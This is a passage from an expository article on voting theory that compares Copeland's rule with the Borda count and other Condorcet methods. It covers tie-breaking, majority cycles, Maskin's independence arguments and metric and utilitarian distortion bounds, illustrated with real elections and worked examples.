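Evidence about whole rankings is less direct. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) used the Scottish elections to measure how well five rules follow majority preferences. It scores a ranking on the pair of candidates whose order has the least support, dividing the share of voters who agree with that order by the share who disagree. The score is capped at 1, which a ranking reaches if it overrules no majority. The Borda ranking in the 51–49 example would score 49/51, or about 0.96, because it overrules only a narrow majority. The Borda count did best of the five, ahead of plurality and the single transferable vote. Copeland's rule wasn't among them, but it would score 1 in any election without cycles or pairwise ties.

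Agreement is lower in data that look less like political elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built elections from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities and universities. In one data set the candidates are Formula 1 drivers, and each lap of a race counts as a voter that ranks them by lap time. From each data set they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

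There was a Condorcet winner in 86 percent of these elections, and the Borda count elected it in 88 percent of those cases overall, but only 77 percent in the Formula 1 data. Both rules therefore elected the Condorcet winner in about 76 percent of all the elections (86 percent times 88 percent). Even if they had always agreed in the 14 percent without a Condorcet winner, they would have agreed in only about 90 percent overall. With 15 candidates, a rival has many more contests to win by large margins, so it makes sense that the rules differ more often here than in elections with a handful of candidates.

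When there was no Condorcet winner, the voting rules agreed much less often, although Borda and Copeland still regularly chose the same candidate. Copeland's rule also produced a tie for first place in 37 percent of these elections, against 3 percent for the Borda count. With 30 voters, two candidates can split the vote evenly, which adds to the number of tied scores, but scores can also tie in large electorates. In the 2022 election for Oakland's District 4 school board seat, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 599, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48. The averaged Borda count elects Resnick, while Copeland's rule leaves all three candidates tied with one win each.

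## Breaking ties and resolving majority cycles

The tie in Oakland would have remained even if a thousand people had submitted each ballot. Hutchinson would have beaten Resnick by 256,000 votes instead of 256, but would still have had one win. Copeland scores count pairwise wins, so with three candidates a score can only be between 0 and 2 however many people vote, and equal scores are common. Under plurality or the Borda count, two candidates tie only if their totals match exactly, which becomes less likely as the totals grow.

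### When a tie is unavoidable

If there is no Condorcet winner and no pairwise contest is tied, adding up the wins shows when there can be a single Copeland winner.

With three candidates and no pairwise ties, there are three pairwise wins in total. If there is no Condorcet winner, no candidate has two wins, so each has one and all three tie.

If four candidates have no pairwise ties and none beats all the others, there are six wins in total and no candidate has more than two. If only one candidate had two wins, the total would be at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so at least two candidates must tie for first place. The scores are either 2, 2, 2, 0 or 2, 2, 1, 1.

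With five candidates, there can be a single Copeland winner even without a Condorcet winner. The candidates share ten pairwise wins. A sole leader who is not a Condorcet winner has three, which leaves seven for the other four candidates, who can have at most two each. The scores must then be 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, as in Fishburn's nine-voter example. Any other set of scores without a Condorcet winner has a tie at the top. Holliday lists the five arrangements of wins that produce such a tie, including one in which every candidate beats two others and loses to two.

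A tied pairwise contest can prevent a tied election. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, A leads with 1½ points. But pairwise ties are rare in large electorates, so with three or four candidates, a large election without a Condorcet winner almost always ends in a Copeland tie.

In *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, Darlington (2016) measured how often Copeland's rule picks a single winner when there is no Condorcet winner. Each simulated election had 75 voters with random opinions of the candidates, and the simulation ran until it had 10,000 elections without a Condorcet winner for each number of candidates.

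| Candidates | Elections with a single Copeland winner, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,344 |
| 6 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 3,350 |
| 8 | 4,034 |
| 9 | 4,510 |
| 10 | 4,959 |

Darlington calls this rate of ties unacceptable and argues that any tie-break would be used so often that it would amount to a different voting system. The criticism is fair for cycles with three or four candidates, where Copeland's rule can narrow the field but never choose a single winner. It matters less if cycles are rare.

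### Choosing a tie-break

Suppose five voters rank four candidates as follows:

- 2 voters: A > B > C > D
- 2 voters: B > C > D > A
- 1 voter: D > A > B > C

| | A | B | C | D | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **B** | 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | – | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| **D** | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 5 |

A and B tie with two wins each. If the Borda count breaks the tie, B wins by 11 points to 8. But C and D are already eliminated, and if the count includes only A and B, A wins by 3 points to 2. B leads the full count only because it does better against C and D.

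A rulebook that says only "break ties by Borda count" could therefore elect either candidate. It needs to specify which candidates the count includes.

In a footnote to *Is Majority Rule the Best Voting Method?* (2003), Dasgupta and Maskin propose breaking ties by Borda count. In their example, 35 percent of voters rank Gore > Bush > Nader, 33 percent rank Bush > Nader > Gore, and 32 percent rank Nader > Gore > Bush. Each candidate wins one pairwise contest, so all three tie, and Gore wins the tie-break with 202 points to Bush's 201 and Nader's 197. Because every candidate is tied, the result is the same whether the Borda count includes all the candidates or only the tied ones. Holliday reads a 2004 article by the same two economists as including all the candidates.

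Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, describes the system that the International Skating Union introduced in 1998, often called the one-by-one rule. Each skater got a full point for every other skater they beat or tied with among the judges, and Borda scores over the whole field broke ties in points. With the five ballots above, this system would put B first. Truchon finds the combination curious because Copeland's rule and the Borda count can rank the same competitors in opposite orders.

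The number of points given for a tied contest can also decide who reaches the tie-break. In one of Truchon's examples, with eight judges and five skaters, A wins one contest and ties three, while B and C each win two, tie one and lose one. With half a point for a tie, all three have 2½ points, and B wins on Borda scores with 18 to A's 17 and C's 16. The skating rule gives a full point for a tie, so A has 4 points to 3 each for B and C and wins without a tie-break.

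*Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (2021) describes a similar tie-break, based on the total votes for and against each candidate in all the one-on-one contests, and likens it to point difference in a sports tournament. These totals rank the candidates in the same order as the full Borda count.

Second-order Copeland, better known for being computationally hard to manipulate, breaks ties without using margins. It adds up the Copeland scores of the opponents each tied candidate has beaten, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. In the five-voter example, A beat B and C, whose scores add up to 3, while B beat C and D, whose scores add up to 2, so A wins.

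This method can't break a three-candidate cycle, because each candidate has beaten one opponent, whose own score is 1. The same is true of any tie-break that uses only wins and losses and satisfies Rubinstein's anonymity axiom, which requires all three to rank equally. Breaking the tie requires margins, other information from the ballots, or chance.

Holliday's method elects the candidate with the most wins and breaks ties in favor of the tied candidate with the smallest losing margin. Holliday designed it for elections like Alaska's, where four candidates advance to the general election. Without pairwise ties, each of the tied leaders in such an election has exactly one defeat, so there is only one margin per candidate to compare. In the five-voter example, A and B both lost by one vote, so the method would choose between them at random. Equal margins like this are unlikely in a large electorate.

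The tie-breaks also disagree about Oakland:

| Tie-break | Uses margins? | Five-voter example | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count with all candidates | Yes | B | Resnick |
| Borda count with tied candidates only | Only if three or more are tied | A | Resnick |
| Second-order Copeland | No | A | Still tied |
| Smallest defeat | Yes | Still tied | Hutchinson |

Resnick won by 599 and lost by 256, for a total margin of 343, while Hutchinson won by 256 and lost by 48, for a total of 208. The Borda count therefore favors Resnick, mostly because of the big win over Manigo. The smallest-defeat method ignores the sizes of wins and picks Hutchinson, who would have needed only 49 more supporters to become the Condorcet winner, compared with 257 for Resnick.

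One way to break a tie between two candidates is to choose the one who won the contest between them. Darlington tested this tie-break for minimax, a rule that compares candidates by their largest defeats. In 10,000 simulated ties, it picked the candidate closer to the center of the electorate only 4,229 times, worse than a coin toss. The result may not carry over to Copeland ties, because the simulated candidates had tied on the size of their largest defeat, but it is a reason to test a tie-break even if it sounds fair.

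### A losing candidate can change the tie-break

Suppose A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 6, and C beats A by 4. B has the smallest defeat and the highest Borda score, because its margins add up to 4, while those of A and C each add up to −2.

Now D enters the race. D loses to A by 10 and to B by 2, but beats C by 8. A and B each have two wins, while C and D have one. The tie-breaks now give these results:

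- Smallest defeat still elects B, who lost by 2 while A lost by 4.
- The Borda count with all four candidates elects A, whose margins add up to 8 while B's add up to 6.
- The Borda count with only the tied candidates elects A, who beat B.
- Second-order Copeland elects A, by 3 to 2.

Under either version of the Borda tie-break, D's entry changes the winner from B to A, even though D loses to both. Holliday calls a candidate like D a spoiler and shows that the smallest-defeat method is immune to this problem. Under that method, a new candidate can still change the winner, but only by winning the election or by beating the old winner head-to-head.

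With five candidates, "smallest defeat" also needs a precise definition. Suppose everyone has two wins, A's defeats are by 6 and 2 votes, B's are both by 4, and everyone else loses by more. A has the smallest single defeat, but B has the smaller worst defeat. Holliday's original proposal would have elected B, but the later version elects A, because reversing A's two-vote defeat would give A the most wins outright. Holliday also thinks voters would find "smallest loss" easier to understand than "smallest worst loss". With five candidates and no pairwise ties, the two versions can differ only when everyone has two wins.

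### Rules that use margins from the start

Other rules use margins to resolve cycles without first looking for the candidates with the most wins:

- Minimax elects the candidate whose largest defeat is smallest.
- Ranked pairs takes the pairwise wins from largest to smallest, keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept, and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting order.
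- The Schulze method measures each chain of wins by its smallest margin and elects a candidate whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.
- Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' individual pairwise preferences.

All four elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. In a three-candidate cycle with different margins, they elect the candidate with the smallest defeat, so they would choose Hutchinson in Oakland.

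They also agree on Fishburn's nine-voter example, where they elect A instead of the Copeland winner, B. Ranked pairs first keeps A's wins over B and C, both by 5 votes. It then keeps B's wins over C, D and E, and C's wins over D and E, all by 3. Of the remaining one-vote wins, it drops D's and E's wins over A, because each would complete a cycle, and keeps E's win over D. The final order is A, B, C, E, D.

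Kemeny's rule gives the same order, since that order contradicts only two majorities, each by a single vote. Under minimax, A's largest defeat is by 1 vote, compared with 5 for B. Under the Schulze method, A's direct win over B has a strength of 5, while B's strongest chain back to A, through D or E, has a strength of only 1.

Minimax can give a very different result from the other three. Darlington's example is a village election with 605 voters, in which candidates A, B and C each favor a different site for a park. A beats B by 201 votes, B beats C by 203, and C beats A by 201. A fourth candidate, D, wants more time to study the sites and loses to each of the others by one vote. Copeland's rule ties A, B and C with two wins each and puts D last. Minimax elects D because D's largest defeat is by one vote.

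Darlington considers D the obvious winner, because D would become the Condorcet winner if one voter moved D from last place to first. Any other candidate would need more than 100 voters to change their ballots. D is the first choice of 302 voters and the last choice of the other 303. Of the 21 voting systems Darlington examined, D loses under 18, including Copeland's rule, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule. These four always elect a member of the Smith set, which here is A, B and C.

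Holliday's tie-break can be seen as a compromise between Copeland's rule and minimax. Holliday proved that, for up to four candidates and when no two margins are equal, it is the only method based on margins that satisfies five particular axioms. Copeland's rule fails only the axiom that requires a single winner whenever all the margins are different. Minimax fails only Win Dominance, which rules out a candidate Y if some candidate X beats Y and also beats everyone Y beats by at least as much as Y does. Win Dominance would rule out D in the village election, since A beats D and D beats nobody. Holliday admits that Win Dominance is probably the least compelling of the five axioms.

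Kemeny's rule is the hardest of the four to compute. The number of possible rankings grows from 120 for five candidates to more than two quintillion for 20 skaters. Truchon showed that Copeland scores can reduce the work by dividing the competitors into groups, leaving only the order within each group to compute. If the scores are 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, for example, the top three have nine wins between them. Three of those wins come from their contests with each other, so the other six must come from each of them beating both of the bottom two. The top three therefore stay above the bottom two in the Kemeny ranking, and only the cycle among them is left to resolve.

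Maximal lotteries resolve cycles by chance, with odds that depend on the margins. Each candidate X gets a probability *p*(X), chosen so that for every candidate Y:

sum over X of *p*(X) × (margin of X over Y) ≥ 0

The condition means that no candidate beats the lottery on average, counting defeats as negative margins. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

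For Oakland, the formula gives Hutchinson a 66 percent chance, Manigo 28 percent and Resnick 5 percent. Resnick has the smallest chance despite being the Borda winner, because Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes but lost to Manigo by only 48. Manigo's probability has to be more than five times Resnick's, or Hutchinson would beat the lottery on average. If the calculation ignored margins, each candidate would have a one-in-three chance.

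### How often cycles occur

Cycles are rare in large political elections. Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the outcomes of vote-casting in actual elections*, found a fair number of cycles in their data, but thought that the small numbers of voters in those elections could explain most or all of them. They concluded that the data were consistent with cycles occurring very rarely, if at all, in elections with many voters. That fits the American and Scottish elections in the *BallotRank* data, nearly all of which had a Condorcet winner.

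One explanation is that voters' rankings follow a pattern. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if Nader, Gore and Bush stand in that order from left to right, few voters who think in left–right terms would rank Bush first, Nader second and Gore last. Their example of a cycle needs a third of the electorate to do so. If everyone ranks candidates by a single left–right spectrum, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

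How often simulated elections lack a Condorcet winner depends heavily on what the simulation assumes about voters. With 75 voters and five candidates, Darlington found no Condorcet winner in 26 percent of elections when opinions were random. Combined with the tie rate in the earlier table, this implies that Copeland's rule would fail to pick a single winner in about 22 percent of such elections. Darlington also ran a spatial model, which places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map and assumes that voters prefer closer candidates. Darlington had to generate more than 12 million elections of the same size with this model to find 20,000 without a Condorcet winner, or fewer than one in 600.

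The spatial model is probably the better guide to political elections. According to Darlington, Tideman and Plassmann tested 12 models against data from hundreds of real elections, and only a spatial model fit well. Darlington's objection to Copeland's rule is therefore weaker for political elections, because few of them need a tie-break.

The online polls in the same data lacked a Condorcet winner much more often, although with few voters the cause can be a tied contest rather than a cycle. *The Marquis de Condorcet*, a guide on CIVS, a website for running ranked polls, says that cycles involving the top candidate don't seem to happen often and that the choice of method for resolving them usually doesn't change who wins.

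The choice matters more when the aim is to rank everyone. Truchon found 19 cycles in 30 Olympic skating competitions held between 1976 and 2002, including one among nine skaters. This was surprising because the judges were supposed to assess the same performances by the same standards. Most of the cycles were among skaters in the middle of the field, and only one competition lacked a clear Condorcet winner, so a rule would often have had to resolve a cycle to rank all the skaters but hardly ever to award the gold medal.

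## Deciding whether margins should count

Copeland's rule and the Borda count can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the 51–49 example, where 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > C > A, Copeland's rule elects A, while the Borda count elects B because of its 100–0 win over C. Which result is better depends on what that win shows about B.

### How many voters and how strongly they feel

A pairwise margin measures how many more voters prefer one candidate to the other, but not how strongly voters feel. If all 100 voters rank B above C, they could be passionate about it or almost indifferent.

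The same ballots can even fit opposite accounts of what would be best for the voters. Suppose each voter values each candidate on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Values of the 51 voters | Values of the 49 voters | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Account 1** | A 1, B 0.9, C 0.8 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0 | 51 | 94.9 |
| **Account 2** | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | B 0.2, C 0.15, A 0.1 | 55.9 | 14.9 |

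Every ballot and margin is the same in both accounts, even though B is much better for the group in the first and A is much better in the second.

If voters graded candidates instead of ranking them, they would have a reason to exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, give the example of a voter who honestly rates two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10 but can help the favorite more by writing 10 and 1. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, adds that anyone can check a ranking by offering the voter a choice, while no similar experiment reveals how strong a preference is. Lotteries come closest, but they measure attitudes to risk.

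### Inferring strength from rankings

Maskin argues that rankings still contain indirect evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose an outsider knows that a voter values three candidates at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, but not which value belongs to which candidate. If the voter ranks C between A and B, then A and B must have the values 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. The gap is only 0.5 if C is at the top and 0.3 if C is at the bottom.

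This works for any three values, as long as the outsider has no reason to match particular values with particular candidates, an assumption Maskin calls exchangeability. The two smaller gaps always add up to the large one, so on average the gap is twice as big when C is in between. The Borda count uses the same ratio, since a candidate gains two points on another from a ballot that ranks someone between them and one point from a ballot that doesn't.

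In the 51–49 example, B leads because the 49 ballots that favor B over A rank C between the two and so count double, while the 51 that favor A don't. The evidence about strength of preference comes from where voters rank C, which affects both candidates' margins against C, and not from the two-vote margin between A and B.

Using C's position in this way violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, since only voters' rankings of A against B may decide the order of those two. The condition has a good reason behind it. Maskin illustrates it with three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries:

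- 40 percent: Trump > Kasich > Rubio
- 25 percent: Rubio > Kasich > Trump
- 35 percent: Kasich > Trump > Rubio

Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25 percent who rank Rubio first moved him to the bottom of their ballots, Kasich would win with 60 percent of first choices. The winner would change from Trump to Kasich even though no voter had changed which of the two they prefer, so Arrow's independence condition rules out plurality.

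Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more candidates can satisfy this condition together with three mild ones: the method must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and not let one person dictate the result. Maskin thinks the condition is stricter than necessary. His weaker version requires the order of A and B to stay the same if no voter changes either their order or the number of candidates between them. Plurality still fails, because Rubio was never between Kasich and Trump on the ballots that changed. The Borda count passes, because a ballot's effect on the difference between two candidates' scores depends only on their order and how many places apart they are.

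Maskin proved that only the Borda count satisfies the weaker version along with a few other conditions. Most are familiar, such as treating all voters alike and all candidates alike, and rewarding a candidate who moves up in a voter's ranking. Another, ranking consistency, requires that if separate groups all produce the same full ranking without ties, the candidate at the top also comes first when the groups combine. This is much weaker than the consistency axiom in Nitzan and Rubinstein's result, and Copeland's rule satisfies it.

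Copeland's rule violates Maskin's weaker independence condition. If three voters rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each candidate has one pairwise win and all three tie. If the third voter then moves C to the bottom, A beats both rivals and finishes above B, although no voter has changed the order of A and B or the number of candidates between them. The Borda count keeps A and B tied.

Copeland's rule also violates a condition called continuity. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win, and A's lead over B then shrinks to zero. Continuity would require A to be at least level with B at that point, but A has half a win and B has one and a half. This failure doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, so Maskin's theorem isn't only an argument about intensity. Maskin's proof also treats the electorate as infinitely divisible. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda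 rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite electorates by requiring that a rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in preferences. Someone who thinks a majority of one should decide a contest may not accept that requirement.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weakened Arrow's condition in a different way and, with five more axioms, arrived at a method called Split Cycle instead of the Borda count. Split Cycle discards the narrowest win in every majority cycle and keeps the other wins. Margins count only as numbers of voters and only to resolve cycles. Split Cycle elects A in the 51–49 example.

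### Ballots that seem to cancel out

Donald Saari's case for the Borda count doesn't rely on guessing how strongly anyone feels. It starts from groups of voters whose ballots seem to cancel out. Suppose nine more people join the 100 voters:

- 3 voters: A > C > B
- 3 voters: C > B > A
- 3 voters: B > A > C

These ballots rank each candidate first three times, second three times and last three times. Saari would say that they favor nobody and shouldn't affect the result. They don't change the Borda result, because each candidate gains nine points. But B now beats A by 55 to 54 and C by 103 to 6, so B becomes the Condorcet winner and replaces A as the Copeland winner.

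The reply is that six of the nine voters prefer B to A, so it is not surprising that adding all nine ballots overturns A's two-vote lead. Treating those ballots as a tie assumes that positions matter more than pairwise majorities, which is what the two sides disagree about. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, cite a long series of papers in which Saari argued for Borda and Mathias Risse for Copeland.

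### Deleting C

The 51–49 election shows the appeal of electing the Condorcet winner, as Condorcet advocated. If C drops out, A beats B by 51 to 49 under either rule. The Copeland winner is still A, but the Borda winner changes from B to A, even though C had no chance of winning and no voter changed their mind about A and B.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, use almost the same example, with a fourth candidate whom 96 of the 100 voters rank last. Their independence condition, which goes back to John Nash, requires the winner to stay the same when a losing candidate drops out. No voting rule can always satisfy it while also picking a single winner, respecting unanimous preferences and treating all voters and all candidates alike. But majority rule, which elects the Condorcet winner, satisfies all these conditions when the rankings voters might hold can't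 produce a cycle.

They point to the 2002 French presidential election, where nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or third among the three main candidates. Majorities can't cycle if nobody ranks a particular candidate second. They proved that whenever some other rule satisfies all the conditions for a given set of possible rankings, majority rule does too. The reverse isn't true, so majority rule works in more situations than any other rule.

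This is a strong argument for electing Condorcet winners, but it gives Copeland's rule no advantage over minimax, ranked pairs or any other method that elects them. If there is a cycle, the Copeland winner can also change when losing candidates withdraw, as D and E did in Fishburn's nine-voter example. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) extend majority rule to cycles by choosing at random from the Smith set instead of counting wins.

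Maskin has therefore helped make the case for both sides. Under the 2008 condition, C is a loser whose departure should not change the result, while in the 2025 paper, C's position is evidence about the strength of other preferences.

In the 51–49 example that evidence is weak. Every voter ranks C immediately below B, so anyone who prefers B to A also has C between them, and we learn nothing from C's position that we didn't already know from the voter's choice between A and B. B and C might be two politicians with the same platform, or two versions of the same proposal. Exchangeability fails here because an outsider would expect B and C to have similar values.

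Maskin answers that a society may choose its voting rule long before it knows the candidates. At that point it has no reason to expect any particular pair to be similar, so the inference holds on average. This seems reasonable for unrelated policy options, but it is less convincing if people can add similar candidates once they know the rule.

Maskin also says his weaker condition prevents spoilers, but his definition of a spoiler covers only candidates whom some voters move to the top of their ballots. Nobody ranks C first, so C doesn't count as a spoiler, even though C's presence decides the Borda election. Maskin accepts that some people think intensity has no place in political elections, but he notes that it is still central to welfare economics, where the candidates are policies.

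### How much a rule can lose when voters care about distance

Another way to compare the rules is by how bad a choice each could make. Distortion measures this as the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total welfare to the winner's. A distortion of 4 means the winner always provides at least a quarter of the welfare the best candidate would.

One version, metric distortion, measures costs instead of welfare. It places every voter and candidate in a common space. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest, and the rule uses only these rankings, not the distances. A candidate's cost is its total distance from all the voters, and distortion is the winner's cost divided by the lowest cost of any candidate.

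Even with two candidates, a rule can elect the one who is farther from voters on average. Suppose A and B are 2 units apart, half the voters are exactly halfway between them, and the other half are at B's position. If the voters in the middle choose A, the vote is tied. A's average distance from voters is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, so electing A triples the average distance. Therefore, no rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee a distortion below three.

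In the 51–49 example, the voters' total distance from the winner can be at most 2.92 times as large if A is elected instead of B, and at most 3.08 times as large if B is elected instead of A. The 100–0 contest doesn't affect either limit, since C could be at the same position as B.

Copeland's rule has a metric distortion of 5. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) credits Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues with showing this, and notes that some elections reach the bound. The following one comes close. Let X be the best candidate, at 0 on a line, with Y at −2 and W at 2:

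- 49 voters at 0: X > W > Y
- 49 voters at −1: Y > X > W
- 2 voters at a distance of 2 from every candidate: W > Y > X

No ordinary map could show the last two voters, but the model allows them because their distances are consistent with one another. It also lets voters rank equally distant candidates in either order.

X beats W by 98 to 2, W beats Y by 51 to 49, and Y beats X by 51 to 49. Each candidate has one win, so W can win on a tie-break. W's total distance is 249 and X's is 53, a ratio of 4.7. The ratio gets closer to 5 as the electorate grows and the two unusual voters become a smaller share of it. W would win outright, without a tie-break, if there were three Ys at the same position that beat one another in a cycle, because W would then have three victories.

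Every deterministic rule based only on who beat whom has this problem. It has to pick someone from the three-way cycle, and that candidate could always be the one in W's position. So no such rule can have a distortion below 5, and Copeland's rule is as good as any of them by this measure.

The margins would have helped here. The Borda count elects X with 147 votes to Y's 100 and W's 53. But it can do much worse in other elections. Suppose A is at one position and all the other candidates, including B, are together 2 units away. A share *p* of the voters are at A's position and rank B second, while the rest are halfway between the two positions and rank B first and A last. As shown earlier, B can win the Borda count with *p* just below (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates. The ratio of B's cost to A's is:

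(1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*), which approaches 2*m* − 1

That is 5 with three candidates, the same as for Copeland's rule, but 19 with ten. A is the Condorcet winner in these elections, so Copeland's rule would elect A and lose nothing.

Other rules use margins to get a distortion below 5, so the problem is how the Borda count uses them. The first such rule had a distortion of about 4.24, according to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025). That rule elects a candidate who has enough support against every rival, either directly or through one other candidate. Charikar and colleagues lowered the figure to 3.9312. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, reached 3.8284 with longer chains of comparisons. They also proved that no rule can get below 3.1828 if it uses only pairwise vote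 shares and no randomness.

The lowest distortion possible depends on what a rule knows and whether it can use chance:

| What the rule knows | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| Who beat whom | 5 | 4 |
| All pairwise vote shares | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Complete rankings | 3 | Between 2.112 and 2.125 |

Margins therefore improve the guarantee in this setting, but only if a rule uses them differently from the Borda count.

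### Total utility without noise

Utilitarian distortion replaces distances with utilities that each voter assigns to the candidates, and a candidate's welfare is the sum of these utilities. In the classical version, each voter's utilities add up to 1 and every voter ranks the candidates in order of utility. Both Copeland's rule and the Borda count then have unbounded distortion, so either can lose almost all the available welfare.

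A Condorcet winner can have much lower total utility than every other candidate, even if it also wins the Borda count. For example, three voters might have different favorites, X, Y and Z, and all rank W second. W beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the voters rank the remaining candidates so that X, Y and Z each get 4 Borda points, W also wins the Borda count with 6. But if each voter assigns a utility of 0.997 to their favorite and 0.001 to each other candidate, X, Y and Z each have more than 300 times W's total utility. Lowering the utility of the second-place candidate can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

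Critics often say the Borda count favors bland candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the complaint as being that options with broad, moderate approval beat options that people either love or hate. In this example Copeland's rule also chooses W, because counting majorities doesn't measure how little anyone likes W.

Plurality does better by this standard. Its distortion grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, which is the best possible for a rule that doesn't use randomness. Alipour and Goyal find this odd, since plurality ignores most of each ballot and is vulnerable to spoilers. They think such counterintuitive results have limited how much distortion influences the design of real voting systems.

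### Total utility when votes are noisy

Alipour and Goyal changed the model so that voters sometimes rank candidates in the wrong order. Each voter's utilities are between 0 and 1. A voter with utilities *x* for X and *z* for Z ranks X above Z with probability:

1/(1 + e^(−β(*x* − *z*)))

Votes follow utilities more closely when β is higher. At β = 5, a voter puts the better candidate first 62 percent of the time if the gap in utility is 0.1, and 99 percent of the time if the gap is 1.

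In this model, a margin can reflect how strongly voters prefer one option to another. X gets about 62 percent of a large vote if everyone prefers it to Z by 0.1, and about 92 percent if everyone prefers it by 0.5. But X could also get 62 percent because 62 percent of voters strongly prefer X and the rest strongly prefer Z, so the margin alone doesn't show whether voters share a weak preference or are split between strong ones.

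Alipour and Goyal proved the same upper limit on distortion for Copeland's rule and the Borda count in large elections:

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.16 at β = 1, 5.07 at β = 5 and 10.00 at β = 10, however many candidates there are. The guarantee gets worse as votes become more accurate because, with little noise, even a slight preference produces an almost certain vote, so the votes carry less information about how strong preferences are.

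The proof for Copeland's rule uses the two-step property described earlier. Let W be the Copeland winner and X the candidate with the most welfare. Either W beats or ties X, or there is some Y such that W beats or ties Y and Y beats or ties X. Write *U* for a candidate's total utility, *n* for the number of voters and *k* for (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to 1 unless β is small. There are three cases:

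1. **W beats or ties X.** An earlier result for two candidates says that X's welfare is at most β*k*/2 times W's.
2. **W reaches X through Y, and Y has at least half of X's welfare.** The two-candidate result applies to W and Y, so Y's welfare is at most β*k*/2 times W's. X has at most twice as much as Y, which gives β*k*.
3. **W reaches X through Y, and Y has less than half of X's welfare.** Imagine a worthless candidate who gives every voter a utility of 0 and would get *S* votes against Y.
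   - W gets at most β*U*(W)/4 more votes than that against Y, because an extra unit of utility can't add more than β/4 votes. W gets at least *n*/2 votes, so *S* is at least *n*/2 − β*U*(W)/4.
   - X gets at least (*U*(X) − *U*(Y))/2*k* more votes than the worthless candidate, but no more than *n*/2 in total. So *S* is at most *n*/2 − (*U*(X) − *U*(Y))/2*k*.
   - Together these mean that β*U*(W)/4 is at least (*U*(X) − *U*(Y))/2*k*. Since *U*(Y) is less than half of *U*(X), X's welfare is again at most β*k* times W's.

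The Borda proof is similar, but it averages over all the other candidates instead of using a single Y. It relies on the Borda winner scoring at least as high as X and at least as high as the average.

### Elections that come close to the limit

Alipour and Goyal also showed that Copeland's rule can lose nearly a factor of β when β is large. Their construction has three candidates and three types of voter. At β = 100, the utilities could be:

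| Share of voters | X | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

Two-thirds of the voters hardly care who wins, but about 62 percent of them rank W above X, and the same share rank W above Y. W beats Y by 51 to 49, Y beats X by 51 to 49, and X beats W by 59 to 41. X's average utility is 0.322, about 79 times W's average of 0.0041.

W wins only because there is a majority cycle and the tie-break order puts W first. Near-copies of Y could replace the tie-break, as in the metric example, but the cycle is necessary. If there were a Condorcet winner, it would be X or beat X directly, and the limit would be halved, to about 2.53 at β = 5. The construction also produces a lower ratio at that noise level, at most about 3.5 with the same three types of voter, so it doesn't show that Copeland's rule can lose a factor of 5.07.

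The Borda count would elect X here, because X's one loss is narrow and its win is larger. But Paul Gölz and colleagues had already found other elections in which the Borda count loses nearly a factor of β. Alipour and Goyal explain that these elections can involve adding identical copies of a candidate.

Rounding the margins doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a rule uses pairwise vote shares but rounds them down to whole percentage points. Alipour and Goyal construct a cycle in which all three winners get about 50.5 percent, so the rounded results are the same. The rule has to pick one of the three candidates, possibly the one with very little welfare. For any fixed level of rounding and a large enough β, every deterministic rule that uses only rounded margins, or only who beat whom, has a distortion of at least nearly (5/8)β.

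This lower limit allows for a better rule than Copeland's, since 5/8 of β is well below β. It doesn't show that exact margins would help, because the three vote shares in the construction can be almost identical. Maximal lotteries, which choose a winner at random with odds based on the margins, have a distortion of half the Copeland limit.

### What equal worst cases show

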